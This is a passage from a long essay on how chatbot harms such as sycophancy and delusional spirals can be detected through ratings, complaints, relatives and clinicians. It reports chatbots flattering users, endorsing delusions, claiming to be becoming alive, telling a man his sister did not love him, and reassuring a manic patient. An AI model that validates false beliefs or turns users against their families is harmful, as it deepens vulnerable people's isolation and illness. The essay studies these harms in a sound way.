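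There are other explanations for the high ratings. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate conversations are unusual, and they tend to do it when one has gone very well or very badly. Many thumbs-down ratings probably come from failures that anyone can see, such as code that won't run. Advice about a marriage can't fail so visibly, so it might score above baseline even if nobody enjoyed being steered. The same pattern appeared in every subject area, which weakens this last explanation but doesn't rule it out, because some answers within any one area are easier to check than others.

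A thumbs-up can also be correct. Suppose a woman who hates writing asks Claude to word a message to her brother, sends it unchanged, and the two of them make up. The grader might find potential for a distorted action, but she has good reason to be pleased. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering, and that their results may reflect a robust human desire to defer. Cases where users adopted false beliefs are harder to dismiss as harmless, although even there a language model had to determine from a single transcript that the belief was false.

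Ratings would be a poor way to detect rare harms even if every harmed user pressed thumbs-down. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's ratings are thumbs-up, and a new version doubles the share of conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs from 0.076% to 0.152%. If each extra case turned a thumbs-up into a thumbs-down, the share of thumbs-up ratings would fall from 80% to 79.924%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that small at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need more than four million ratings in each group of its A/B test.

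### What people are rating

Factors other than flattery also distort thumbs ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that a team running a commercial chatbot trained models to predict thumbs-up ratings, then found them unsuitable for training the chatbot directly.

Users often left clarifying questions unrated and rated the final answer instead, so models trained to predict their ratings favoured long answers over questions. This matters for Martin, because the most useful reply to his story about his friends laughing might have been "What exactly did they say?" Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so pleasantries got high ratings. The models could detect a user's mood from earlier in the chat and score the last answer accordingly.

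The balance of positive and negative ratings also varied widely between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images. A model could therefore predict the rating from the activity without assessing the answer. This variation is another reason to be cautious about comparing personal conversations with a baseline for all conversations. The team eventually used these models as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

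### Preference models

A preference model may learn from comparisons made more carefully than thumbs ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested whether Anthropic's standard preference model would favour disempowering answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended with the user asking for something like a verdict or an instruction, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering answer from a model.

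For each of the 360, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers, and Opus 4.5 marked which of them supported disempowerment. When a user asked for a moral judgement, for example, simply giving one counted as supporting disempowerment, while asking about the user's own values did not. The researchers then had the preference model pick the best of several candidate answers. The more candidates it had to choose from, the more the final answer depended on its scores. The share of disempowering answers would therefore fall as the number of candidates rose if the model penalised them, and rise if it favoured them.

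Stronger selection by the preference model did not substantially change the share in either direction. This is less alarming than the thumbs data, but selection also removed very little disempowerment, even though Anthropic had trained the model to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers chose the 360 prompts to be difficult, and real conversations would look different. Their grader was also noisy, and sometimes classified two answers with the same advice differently because one added something like "but you know best".

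It also matters whose choices a preference model learns from. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured how often people chose the more agreeable of two answers in three collections of human preferences. A margin of +8.6 points, for instance, means that the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did in 28.4% of cases, less in 19.8%, and equally in the rest.

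| Collection | Who chose | Margin for all claims | Margin when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining that they were the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Paid annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

These results weaken the claim that people always reward flattery. The overall margins are small, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that good data may still train a model to agree with users who are wrong. If most users in the data happen to be right, the model can learn that agreement in general earns a reward.

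Chatbot Arena is the exception in the last column, and it most resembles thumbs ratings because people there judged answers to their own messages. They favoured the more validating answer most strongly when someone was wrong about a moral or personal matter. This result could be partly chance, because it is one of many cells in the analysis, which included cells with as few as about 100 examples. The paid annotators, who were not judging answers about their own disputes, slightly preferred the less validating answer.

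### Does more flattery win more approval?

A more flattering chatbot would always get higher ratings if people liked flattery without limit. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. They told the first to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, gave the second no special instructions, told the third to support users and disagree only very gently, and told the fourth to agree even at the expense of the facts. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions with one version, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated the chatbot on five-point scales.

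The researchers also asked each version factual questions, and a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. The first column of figures below gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of this test. The ratings are given as differences from the objective version's ratings.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | (comparison) | (comparison) |
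| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People rated the objective version lower than the others on both measures, and trusted it less than the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. But they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. This counts against the idea that ratings push developers towards ever more flattery, although the ordinary version was already quite sycophantic, agreeing with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time.

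On the other hand, a developer looking only at these ratings could not have told the version that kept 59.6% of its answers correct from the one that kept 8.7%. This is partly because the task, discussing the four-day week, gave people no factual errors to catch the chatbot endorsing. Naveed and Fain note that they measured accuracy and approval in different settings. Each version had only about 50 raters, so the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings between the ordinary and sycophantic versions.

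Participants who preferred an agreeable version may not have lost anything by it. In a second study, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with feedback from one of the versions, and their writing improved by similar amounts whichever version they used. In the policy discussions, people changed their opinions in roughly 37% of cases, with little difference among the four versions. The clearest difference was in confidence, which fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective chatbot and 3.6% with the ordinary one. Even that result became uncertain after the researchers corrected for running many tests. If it is real, and if some of those people had been too sure of themselves, the objective chatbot helped them even though they rated it lower.

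It is also unclear why they rated it lower. The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as how readily it agreed, so people may have disliked its brusqueness rather than its disagreement. A warmer chatbot might have disagreed just as often without getting lower ratings.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* is consistent with the ratings. It had 1,500 people make decisions that economists study, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. The researchers suggest that existing chatbots may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best. HH may have overshot that point.

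The same experiment contains some of the best evidence that users are right to approve of ordinary chatbots. The ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for the side a person leaned towards than against it. Yet it improved people's accuracy on tasks with right answers by 0.12 standard deviations, and moved people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22. People who called it useful were often right, at least about decisions like these. The experiment did not cover the long, private conversations that worry Martin's friends.

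### Coming back every day

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the proportion of people returning to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure inside OpenAI. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told them that the company tracks this because it sees people returning as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. That is probably true for most people, since they stop using tools that don't help them.

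But in a count of daily users, Brooks, who spent more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, counts the same as someone who asked how many grams there are in an ounce. Measuring hours would distinguish him, but as one of ChatGPT's most devoted users. In the British trial, some people came to want a chatbot more while liking it less, and a company that counted their visits would have seen only that they wanted it more.

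A fall in usage is just as ambiguous. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Experts told the newspaper that it was safer, although some users protested that they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users, and the message linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Some people may have left because GPT-5 was less pleasant or less useful to them, and others because it no longer fed a harmful habit, but a count of daily users doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

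### Forty complaints or five

A person who complains has at least noticed something wrong, so complaints seem a more direct measure. But before a complaint reaches the company, a harmed user has to notice a problem, blame the chatbot for it and report it. Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 people, and 40% of them notice that something in their life has got worse. Half of those blame the chatbot, and a fifth of those who blame it report it. In the second column, only 5% notice.

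| | 40% notice | 5% notice |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Notice the harm | 400 | 50 |
| Blame the chatbot | 200 | 25 |
| Complain | 40 | 5 |

The company receives 40 complaints in one case and 5 in the other, for the same amount of harm. In general:

complaints = people harmed × share who notice × share who blame the chatbot × share who report it

A fall from 40 complaints to 5 could therefore mean that the number of people harmed has fallen from 1,000 to 125, or that it is still 1,000 and fewer of them notice. The company can't tell which, because it sees only the number of complaints. If it replaced crude flattery with a subtler kind that harmed 2,000 people, and 5% of them noticed, it would receive 10 complaints, a quarter as many as before, even though twice as many people were harmed.

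Awareness can also rise without any change in harm. James, the man who spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT, recognised his situation after reading a newspaper article about Brooks. If press coverage raised the share of harmed users who notice from 5% to 20%, complaints would quadruple, and the company might wrongly conclude that its latest version was worse. Coverage could also prompt complaints from people whose troubles had nothing to do with the chatbot.

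Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. They could not tell whether Claude's conversations had become riskier or whether different people had begun to send ratings. For instance, as models improve, people may send fewer ratings about basic mistakes, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones.

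People also notice some kinds of harm more often than others, which skews comparisons based on complaints. Suppose 500 people regret a message that a chatbot wrote for them, and 80% of them notice the harm, while 500 others adopt a false belief from it, and 2% notice. If the same shares as before blame the chatbot and report the harm, the company gets 40 complaints about messages and 1 about beliefs. It might then put most of its effort into the messages, although both harms affected the same number of people.

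Even a complaint that reaches the company may not achieve much. When Brooks complained, OpenAI's support staff referred him to the thumbs-down button. Some of the most useful early reports came from people who were delighted with ChatGPT, so a count of complaints would have left them out. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman and other leaders began receiving puzzling emails in March 2025 from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not checking conversations for signs of psychological distress.

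## What can family and friends see that the user cannot?

Martin won't complain to the chatbot's company about giving up the quiz, because he is pleased to have given it up, but Tom could report it as a harm. Reports from relatives and friends can therefore reveal some harms that ratings and users' own complaints miss. How useful these reports are depends on whether a friend can know things about Martin that he does not know himself.

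### Who knows what about a person

*Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), by the psychologists Simine Vazire and Matthias Mehl, found that people close to someone can estimate that person's everyday behaviour about as accurately as the person can. It also documented how strongly laypeople believe that each person is the best expert on himself. For four days, participants wore a recorder that switched on and off and picked up the sounds of their daily lives. The researchers compared the recordings with estimates of how the participants usually behaved, made by the participants and by people close to them. Participants were more accurate about some behaviours, such as arguing, while friends and relatives were more accurate about others, such as attending class.

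Vazire then asked which traits people judge better in themselves and which their friends judge better. Her self–other knowledge asymmetry (SOKA) model makes two main predictions. People should know better than their friends how anxious or optimistic they are, because their friends cannot observe their feelings. Their friends should know better how intelligent or creative they are, because people have too much at stake to judge these traits well in themselves. Vazire tested these predictions in *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), using ratings of 165 people from the people themselves, four friends each and up to four strangers.

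Vazire also needed a measure that did not depend on anyone's opinion, so she had participants do laboratory tasks. To measure anxiety, she had them give a stern experimenter a speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, and coders looked for nervous movements on the video. Her essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), gives the results.

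| Kind of trait | Examples | More accurate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Anxiety, self-esteem | The person |
| Visible to others | Assertiveness, talkativeness | No difference |
| Flattering to have | Intelligence, creativity | Friends |

Friends were the more accurate judges in the last row, even though they were often generous. Vazire explains in an article for the Association for Psychological Science that they often rated people more highly than people rated themselves, but they exaggerated in proportion. The cleverest people still got the highest ratings from friends, while self-ratings had almost no relationship to the test results. So Tom will probably praise Martin's stories more than they deserve, but he will also praise a good one more than a bad one. Martin could learn something from that difference, which he can't do if his chatbot praises all his stories alike.

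Later findings on abilities are more mixed. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* (Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues, 2018) compared the performance test scores of 233 fourteen-year-olds and 215 eighteen-year-olds with ratings by themselves and their peers. Self-ratings and peer ratings were both valid for creativity, but among the fourteen-year-olds only peer ratings were valid for verbal intelligence. *Believing in one's abilities*, a summary of this research, reports that people mostly knew more than their peers about their own skill in dealing with others, though Martin's friends might have expected to judge that skill better than he could.

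All these studies measured stable traits, whereas harm from a chatbot is a change in the user. Doctors who assess people for dementia have more experience of judging change from the outside. They usually ask a relative as well as the patient whether the patient's memory has got worse, because dementia can damage the memory that the patient needs to make the comparison. An account like this from someone who knows the person, called an informant report, is also useful when the person remembers well but has reasons to understate things. A heavy drinker may do this, for example, though his wife can correct him only about what he drinks at home.

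Martin has some of the same difficulty as the dementia patient when he compares his life now with his life four months ago. Tom also remembers what Martin was like then, but he has not spent those months talking to the chatbot.

Researchers seldom ask people like Tom. Connelly and Ones (2010) observed that fields outside personality and social psychology rarely collect ratings from spouses, friends or other observers. The month-long chatbot trials relied on participants' own answers about their loneliness and how much they socialised. A short questionnaire to one friend of each participant would have been a fairly easy way to check the answers about socialising.

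### What shows from outside

In April 2025, Tom Millar, a former prison guard in Canada, asked ChatGPT a question about the speed of light. According to AFP's *J'ai postulé pour être pape*, he went on to talk to it for up to 16 hours a day, write a 400-page book on cosmology, send dozens of articles to scientific journals, spend 10,000 Canadian dollars on a telescope and apply to be pope. He admits that he annoyed everyone around him. Psychiatric hospitals twice admitted him against his will, and his wife left him.

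Relatives can usually see when someone loses sleep, spends unusually, withdraws from company or becomes suddenly certain of new ideas. These changes overlap with the signs that psychologist Genevieve Bartuski lists in TechRadar's *Do you have ‘AI psychosis’?*, which include social withdrawal, poor concentration and a decline in functioning. Colleagues can notice them too, and some of Allan Brooks's colleagues grew concerned when his work faltered.

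Family and friends often notice changes in a user's behavior before they know a chatbot is involved. In *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, a man using the pseudonym Dex told Harrison Dupré that his wife had begun to behave erratically and to speak and write in what seemed like a foreign language. He discovered only later that she had been talking to what she believed were spiritual entities inside ChatGPT.

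Some signs are much stronger evidence of a delusional spiral than others. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 chatbot users are in a spiral, and that 80 of those 100 sleep badly, as do a tenth of the other users. Then 80 bad sleepers are in a spiral and 9,990 are not, so a user who sleeps badly has less than a 1% chance of being in one. Now suppose that 80 of the 100 announce an astonishing discovery, as does one in 2,000 of the others. Then 80 of the people making such an announcement are in a spiral and about 50 are not, so someone who makes one is more likely than not to be in a spiral. These numbers are invented, but the ordering is probably right. A new certainty is the sign to take most seriously, but somebody like Martin, who merely comes to think less of his friends, may never show it.

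Relatives can't directly see how the person feels. Martin may enjoy company less than he used to and still look cheerful when he turns up. Relatives usually can't see his conversation with the chatbot either. If they glance over his shoulder, they see only a few lines, which may be about something ordinary like a recipe.

### Sophie Rottenberg

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old whose family was watching her closely. She had left her job as a health policy analyst, travelled for a summer and started looking for work. In the autumn of 2024 she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. When she complained of anxiety and poor sleep, they blamed the job search. Around Thanksgiving she used the word depression for the first time.

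Her father, Jonathan Rottenberg, is a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself. He helped her find a therapist, and her parents took her physical symptoms to doctors. She died by suicide in early February 2025. Neither her parents nor her best friend knew how bad things were, and her therapist did not know that she was suicidal.

Months later the friend asked to see Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. Rottenberg had used it mostly as an assistant, for recipes, job applications and puppy names. She had also used a prompt from Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry, and had told it about her suicidal thoughts. Her mother, Laura Reiley, remembers slow mornings when her daughter had clearly been on her phone for a while. It did not occur to Reiley that her daughter was spending hours of that time talking to a chatbot.

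Her parents acted on the signs they could see, even though each had an ordinary explanation. They did not have her own account of her feelings, and her father's expertise could not provide it. According to Vazire's model, nobody else can judge those feelings as well as she can.

Reiley thinks the chatbot made the concealment possible. Without it, she told NPR, there would probably have been "more spillover" into her daughter's relationships with real people, and her daughter might be alive. This is a reasonable fear, since someone who has confided in a chatbot may feel less need to confide in anyone else. But people hid suicidal thoughts from those closest to them long before chatbots existed. When her daughter told ChatGPT about hers, its reply included advice to talk to a therapist and the number of the US crisis line, 988. Her daughter was already seeing a therapist and did not tell the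 therapist about these thoughts. We can't tell from the log whom she would have told without ChatGPT.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. NPR calculates that this is more than 1.35 million people a week, if ChatGPT has 900 million users. Their families can't read those conversations and, unless the user has agreed to something like an alert to a chosen contact, may know no more than Rottenberg's parents did.

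### The Human Line Project

Relatives of people in delusional spirals have set up their own register of cases. Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old from Quebec, started the Human Line Project in 2025 after a court ordered his uncle into hospital. TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT gli diceva che non era pazzo* reports that the uncle, a divorced man in his fifties with no psychiatric history, wrote to Brisson that his ChatGPT was becoming sentient and invited him to test it. Brisson told the chatbot that it was breaking its own safety rules and expected it to back down, but it answered that something alive was taking shape inside it.

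When the uncle's sister suggested that he might be losing his mind, the chatbot told him that she clearly did not love him. Soon afterwards he wrote to her that he would spit on her grave. Brisson's mother and grandmother then asked for the uncle to be admitted to hospital. He showed the police who came for him a message in which ChatGPT told him he was neither mad nor psychotic, only a very intelligent man exploring deep questions.

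Brisson put a form online where people could describe similar experiences, and he and others searched Reddit for more. The form led to a support group, which Brooks helps to run. It had about two dozen active members in July 2025 and about 400 by 2026, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, though only about 20 attend meetings in a given week. Users and relatives have separate channels. Dex, who moderates the relatives' side, told Harrison Dupré that people whose loved one has disappeared or is divorcing them can find it traumatic to talk to someone who still half believes in a chatbot's revelations. The two sides share a weekly call, where relatives can hear from users how good a spiral felt.

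The register had received 350 cases by March 2026, according to Futurism. It is especially useful to researchers because relatives can submit a case while the user is still delighted with the chatbot. TecnoAndroid reports that psychiatrists at King's College London, with Brisson as a co-author, analysed 185 of its accounts in September 2026. They recognised delusions in 102, most often the belief that the AI was conscious. The chatbot went along with the ideas in about half of the cases and contradicted them in only three. This doesn't show how often chatbots contradict people, because someone whose chatbot talked them out of a delusion had little reason to fill in the form, and a relative who never saw the conversation could not report what it contained.

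The register also cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm. By Brisson's account in Futurism, the first eight responses to his form included six suicides or hospitalisations. Severe cases are overrepresented because people write to strangers about the worst things that happen to their families, and because members of the group look on Reddit for people who have told such stories and invite them to join. The total, however, understates how common harm is. When the register held nearly 250 cases, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, or one case for every 3.2 million. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of mania or psychosis in a given week. The number of cases also depends on how many people have heard of the project, which has been in the news a good deal and works with lawyers who sue chatbot companies.

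The cases can still show that something happens and how it tends to go. The 350 accounts come from people who mostly did not know one another, so they are useful for this, particularly where the same details recur.

### Why contradiction fails

The uncle's sister told him that he seemed unwell, and Brooks's brother did much the same. In both cases the user took the objection to the chatbot, which explained it away.

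Contradicting someone's belief can fail even when no chatbot is involved. Bartuski says that people with delusional thinking look for whatever confirms their belief and ignore the rest. A belief can also lead someone to expect the objection. If Martin thinks that his friends pity him, he will expect them to deny it, since people who pity you rarely say so. Their denial is then about as likely whether he is right or wrong, so under Bayes' rule it should hardly change his belief. Admitting the mistake is also humiliating, which Brisson compares to the difficulty of recognising an abusive relationship. Even people without delusions seldom revise their view of themselves when others disagree. Vazire writes that her group had not managed to change self-views with small doses of feedback.

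Supporters in Brisson's group use a method called LEAP. The psychologist Xavier Amador developed it with Aaron Beck, a founder of cognitive therapy, drawing partly on mistakes Amador had made with his brother, who has schizophrenia. As Amador explains in The Carlat Report's *When Patients Don't Know They Are Ill*, the relative first listens without judging, then empathises and treats the person's feelings as normal, looks for things they agree on, and works with the person as a partner on those.

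Boston University's *LEAP for Pills in the Trash Transcription* (2023) comments on a demonstration in which a young woman talks to a man who has thrown away his medication. She repeats back what he has told her and says that she would feel the same in his place, which surprises him. She does not say that she is worried or remind him what the doctors said in hospital. They agree on several things, but he has not agreed to take the pills, and the commentary treats the talk as groundwork for later ones.

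This differs from the flattery that caused the trouble, though the two may look alike, because the listener doesn't agree with the belief. Tom can tell Martin that it must be miserable to think your friends pity you, and that he would stay away too if he thought his did, without agreeing that Martin's friends pity him.

There is little evidence that LEAP works on delusional spirals. Moderators told Harrison Dupré that the group has helped several people out of them, but Brisson and Brooks also said that they succeed most often with people who have already begun to doubt. Some of those people would probably have recovered anyway. The uncle held on to his belief despite the efforts of his family, the hospital and strangers online, then lost it one day for no apparent reason. If a relative had started using LEAP the week before, it would have seemed to be the cause.

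The theory behind LEAP may not fit these cases either. The Henry Amador Center on Anosognosia's *LEAP (Listen - Empathize - Agree - Partner)* explains that many people with serious mental illness refuse treatment because of anosognosia, a neurological symptom that leaves them unable to understand that they are ill. The handout states, "It's not denial." Brooks had no history of mental illness, and half an hour of comparing two chatbots was enough to change his mind. Applying the theory to Martin would be worse, because it would let his friends treat his disagreement as a symptom.

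The better argument for LEAP is that a failed attempt does little harm, because a relative who listens to no effect can try again later. Stephan Taylor, a psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, gives relatives similar advice in Gavin's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk*. He tells them to ask questions, listen and introduce counterarguments gently, because people with a developing psychosis may feel that their family is against them and shut them out. He thinks more forceful help may be necessary when people are a danger to themselves or others, or are seriously neglecting themselves.

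### When the outsider is wrong

The relatives described so far have mostly been right. But suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether it is normal for a husband to read her messages and keep her bank card, and it tells her that it isn't. Over the following weeks she stays up late on her phone, spends money without telling him, avoids his family and is suddenly sure that the marriage is bad for her. Her husband can truthfully report all of this, and he may add that a machine has turned her against him. Nobody could tell his report from that of a frightened and loving husband without hearing from her.

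Even honest relatives have a stake in what they describe. Tom, for example, has lost his lift to dialysis, and Dex asked for a pseudonym because he and his wife are in divorce litigation. Dex's account may be accurate, but it appears without his wife's side. An observer with less to lose is a useful check, as is a second observer who has not compared notes with the first. Colleagues are therefore useful observers, although they see less than relatives do.

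Dislike of the technology can also distort what people report. The TechRadar journalist heard from people who thought their bosses, partners or relatives might have "AI psychosis", and she suspects the term is overused. Jeff Clark, a psychiatrist she interviewed, says some people use it for software developers who are intensely enthusiastic about AI and neglect their sleep. Martin's friends could ask themselves whether they would worry as much if he had given up the quiz for night fishing.

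Chatbots and other relatives can also reinforce a family member's view of the user. One member of the support group, a father whose wife was using ChatGPT to communicate with what she called spirits, told Futurism that if he asked it whether she was crazy, it would agree that the situation was awful. "It just tells me what I want to hear," he said. He trusted the other members more because they had been through the same thing. But most of them had reached the same conclusion about their own relatives before they joined, so if a man mistook his wife's new religion for a delusion, there might be no one in the group who would tell him. Brooks concedes that spiritual beliefs are difficult, asking how you can tell someone that they are wrong.

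Friends and family can judge a user too kindly. Those in Vazire's study were generally too generous, and the four friends to whom Brooks showed his new mathematics were enthusiastic about it. Other users have nobody close enough to judge them. Brisson's uncle was lonely and recently divorced before he started using the chatbot, and by the end he had cut off most of his family. Outsiders are least likely to be watching the people who talk to a chatbot because they are alone.

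### Former users and second chatbots

Chad Nicholls, a software engineer with four children, talked to ChatGPT through a headset from six in the morning until two at night. He believed that he and ChatGPT were teaching all language models to feel empathy. His relationships with his family suffered, but he carried on for months. Then he saw Brooks on television describing very similar claims that a chatbot had made to Brooks, and wondered how likely that was. Millar also began to have doubts after reading about another Canadian with a similar story.

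A former user can show that the chatbot's praise was not personal, which a wife or brother usually can't. He also has no family quarrel with the user. Researchers have started to use former users' accounts as evidence. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through a spiral. All nine had already settled on that description, so the interviews provide little evidence about people who had similar conversations and think they gained from them.

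Former users can't always persuade current ones. While Brisson's uncle was in hospital, somebody sent him links to Facebook groups where hundreds of people described the same unique bond with an AI. He told his story there, and when people objected, he passed their objections to the chatbot, which persuaded him that he was more special than the others. Brooks says that for every email he gets from someone like Nicholls, he gets another insisting that he was never deluded and had been onto something.

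A second chatbot is easier to consult than any of these people, and the user doesn't lose face by asking it. Taylor suggests that relatives propose it, and says that in some cases this has been enough for the delusion to diminish over time. His colleagues' early findings show that common chatbots vary widely in how they respond to delusional ideas, so the second may be no sounder than the first. The wording matters too, as Brooks found when he rephrased his question to Gemini. The safest way is to open a new chat, describe the claim as someone else's, and ask how likely it is to be true.

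A second chatbot can check claims about mathematics or encryption using what it has learned. If Martin asked one whether his friends pity him, it would have no information about them except what he told it.

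## What can clinicians establish, and what do they miss?

If Tom persuaded Martin to see a psychiatrist, she could question Martin in private, ask Tom for his account, and compare both with what she has seen in other patients. In extreme cases, she could legally help keep a patient in hospital. But psychiatrists developed these methods for people who are ill, and Martin may not be ill.

### Insight

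Psychiatrists have long treated patients who deny being ill. Insight is their term for a patient's awareness that his experiences or beliefs are symptoms of illness, and they regard it as a matter of degree. In 1990 the British psychiatrist Anthony David proposed that insight has three parts, which can occur separately: knowing that one is mentally ill, recognising that particular experiences such as hearing voices are abnormal, and accepting treatment. Clinicians usually judge insight from an interview. The Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, a standard rating scale for schizophrenia, scores lack of judgement and insight from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme).

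A chatbot can make it harder to judge whether a patient has insight into his illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose partner and friend brought him to an emergency department. He had taken psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine and cocaine, had slept about five hours in six nights, and believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. When he asked ChatGPT what mania was, it told him that people with mania usually lose insight, and added, "But you're here, checking in, wanting care." It treated his question as a sign that he was well. Allan Brooks got much the same answer each time he asked whether he was delusional. Such a patient can truthfully tell a doctor that he has considered whether he is ill. That sounds like insight, but he may only have accepted the chatbot's reassurance.

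Another, older weakness of insight ratings is that patients score worse for disagreeing with the clinician, so a rating is only as good as the clinician's diagnosis. The man with mania had other symptoms that supported his diagnosis, including pressured speech and lack of sleep. If a psychiatrist rated Martin's insight into the harm his chatbot was doing, a poor score would show only that he disagreed with her about whether it was harming him.

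### Delusions and other false beliefs

Psychiatrists also have to decide what kind of belief they are dealing with. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) compare the two main diagnostic manuals in *An Echo Chamber of One*. The American DSM-5-TR defines delusions as beliefs that stay fixed despite conflicting evidence. The international ICD-11 adds that the beliefs are not normal in the person's culture. An overvalued idea is an unreasonable belief that someone holds persistently but can admit might be wrong. An unusual belief is one that few people share, and it need not be a sign of illness.

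It is hard to say whether Brooks had a delusion or a mistaken belief that the chatbot was helping to maintain. He dismissed his brother's objections for weeks, as someone with a delusion might, and then gave up the belief in half an hour. A person who trusts an adviser with an answer to every doubt can keep a false belief without any fault in his reasoning, as the simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' model did. A clinician therefore can't tell the two apart from a person's resistance alone.

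A clinician could find out more by seeing what happens when the conversations stop. Stephan Taylor, a Michigan psychiatrist, told Gavin that in some cases separating the person from the chatbot was enough for the delusion to fade over time. Those beliefs may have depended on the chatbot. However, some delusions fade anyway, and someone who stops chatting at three in the morning may also sleep more, which could explain the improvement.

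The cultural part of the definition is also hard to apply. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a July 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults thought AI systems were already conscious. The same belief was the most common theme among the delusional accounts in the Human Line Project's register. That belief alone can't be enough for a diagnosis, and a clinician would have to ask how certain the person is and what he has done because of it.

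Even specialists disagree about particular cases. For *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan et al., 2026), pairs of clinicians judged whether each of 185 accounts from that register described delusions. Their agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.52), partly because the accounts were short and didn't always make clear how firmly the person held the belief.

Martin's suspicion that his friends pity him is ordinary and might be true. He is only 60% certain of it, so it isn't a delusion under either definition. If he became nearly certain and arranged his life around it, a psychiatrist who had some reason to think it unreasonable might call it an overvalued idea.

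### What relatives add

Psychiatrists can go beyond the patient's own account by taking a collateral history, the clinical term for an informant report. They need it most when the patient's insight is poor.

Morrin and colleagues' data suggest how much other people's accounts can add. People writing about themselves sent 95 of the accounts, and relatives, partners, friends and others sent the remaining 90. About 60% of the second group's accounts described a loss of insight, compared with 22% of the first group's. For social isolation, the figures were 84% and 31%. The form for relatives included a direct question about isolation, which may explain part of that gap, but none about insight. However, the two groups described different people, and relatives may have written in about more severe cases. A proper test would compare both kinds of account of the same person.

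Relatives' accounts can also leave out what the patient would have mentioned. Of the people who wrote about themselves, 55% reported an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of the accounts from others. Their form didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. A clinician who read only the accounts from others might wrongly conclude that chatbots had mostly harmed people with no psychiatric history.

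### Cases and causes

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned of chatbot-related delusions in an August 2023 editorial, before doctors had published any cases. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he had tried chatbots himself and had a "gut feeling" that they could be risky for people prone to delusions. Chatbot users, and especially their relatives, then wrote to him with supporting stories.

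The first detailed case reports followed in late 2025. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking ChatGPT whether her dead brother had left a digital version of himself. ChatGPT warned her it could not replace him or recover his full consciousness, but she kept pressing, and it told her she was "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. Her doctors read the logs and concluded that the chatbot had helped to form her delusions.

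Three months later, she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted a prescribed stimulant and slept badly while travelling. The delusion about her brother came back, this time largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports the opposite explanation, that the chatbot mostly supplied the content of an illness.

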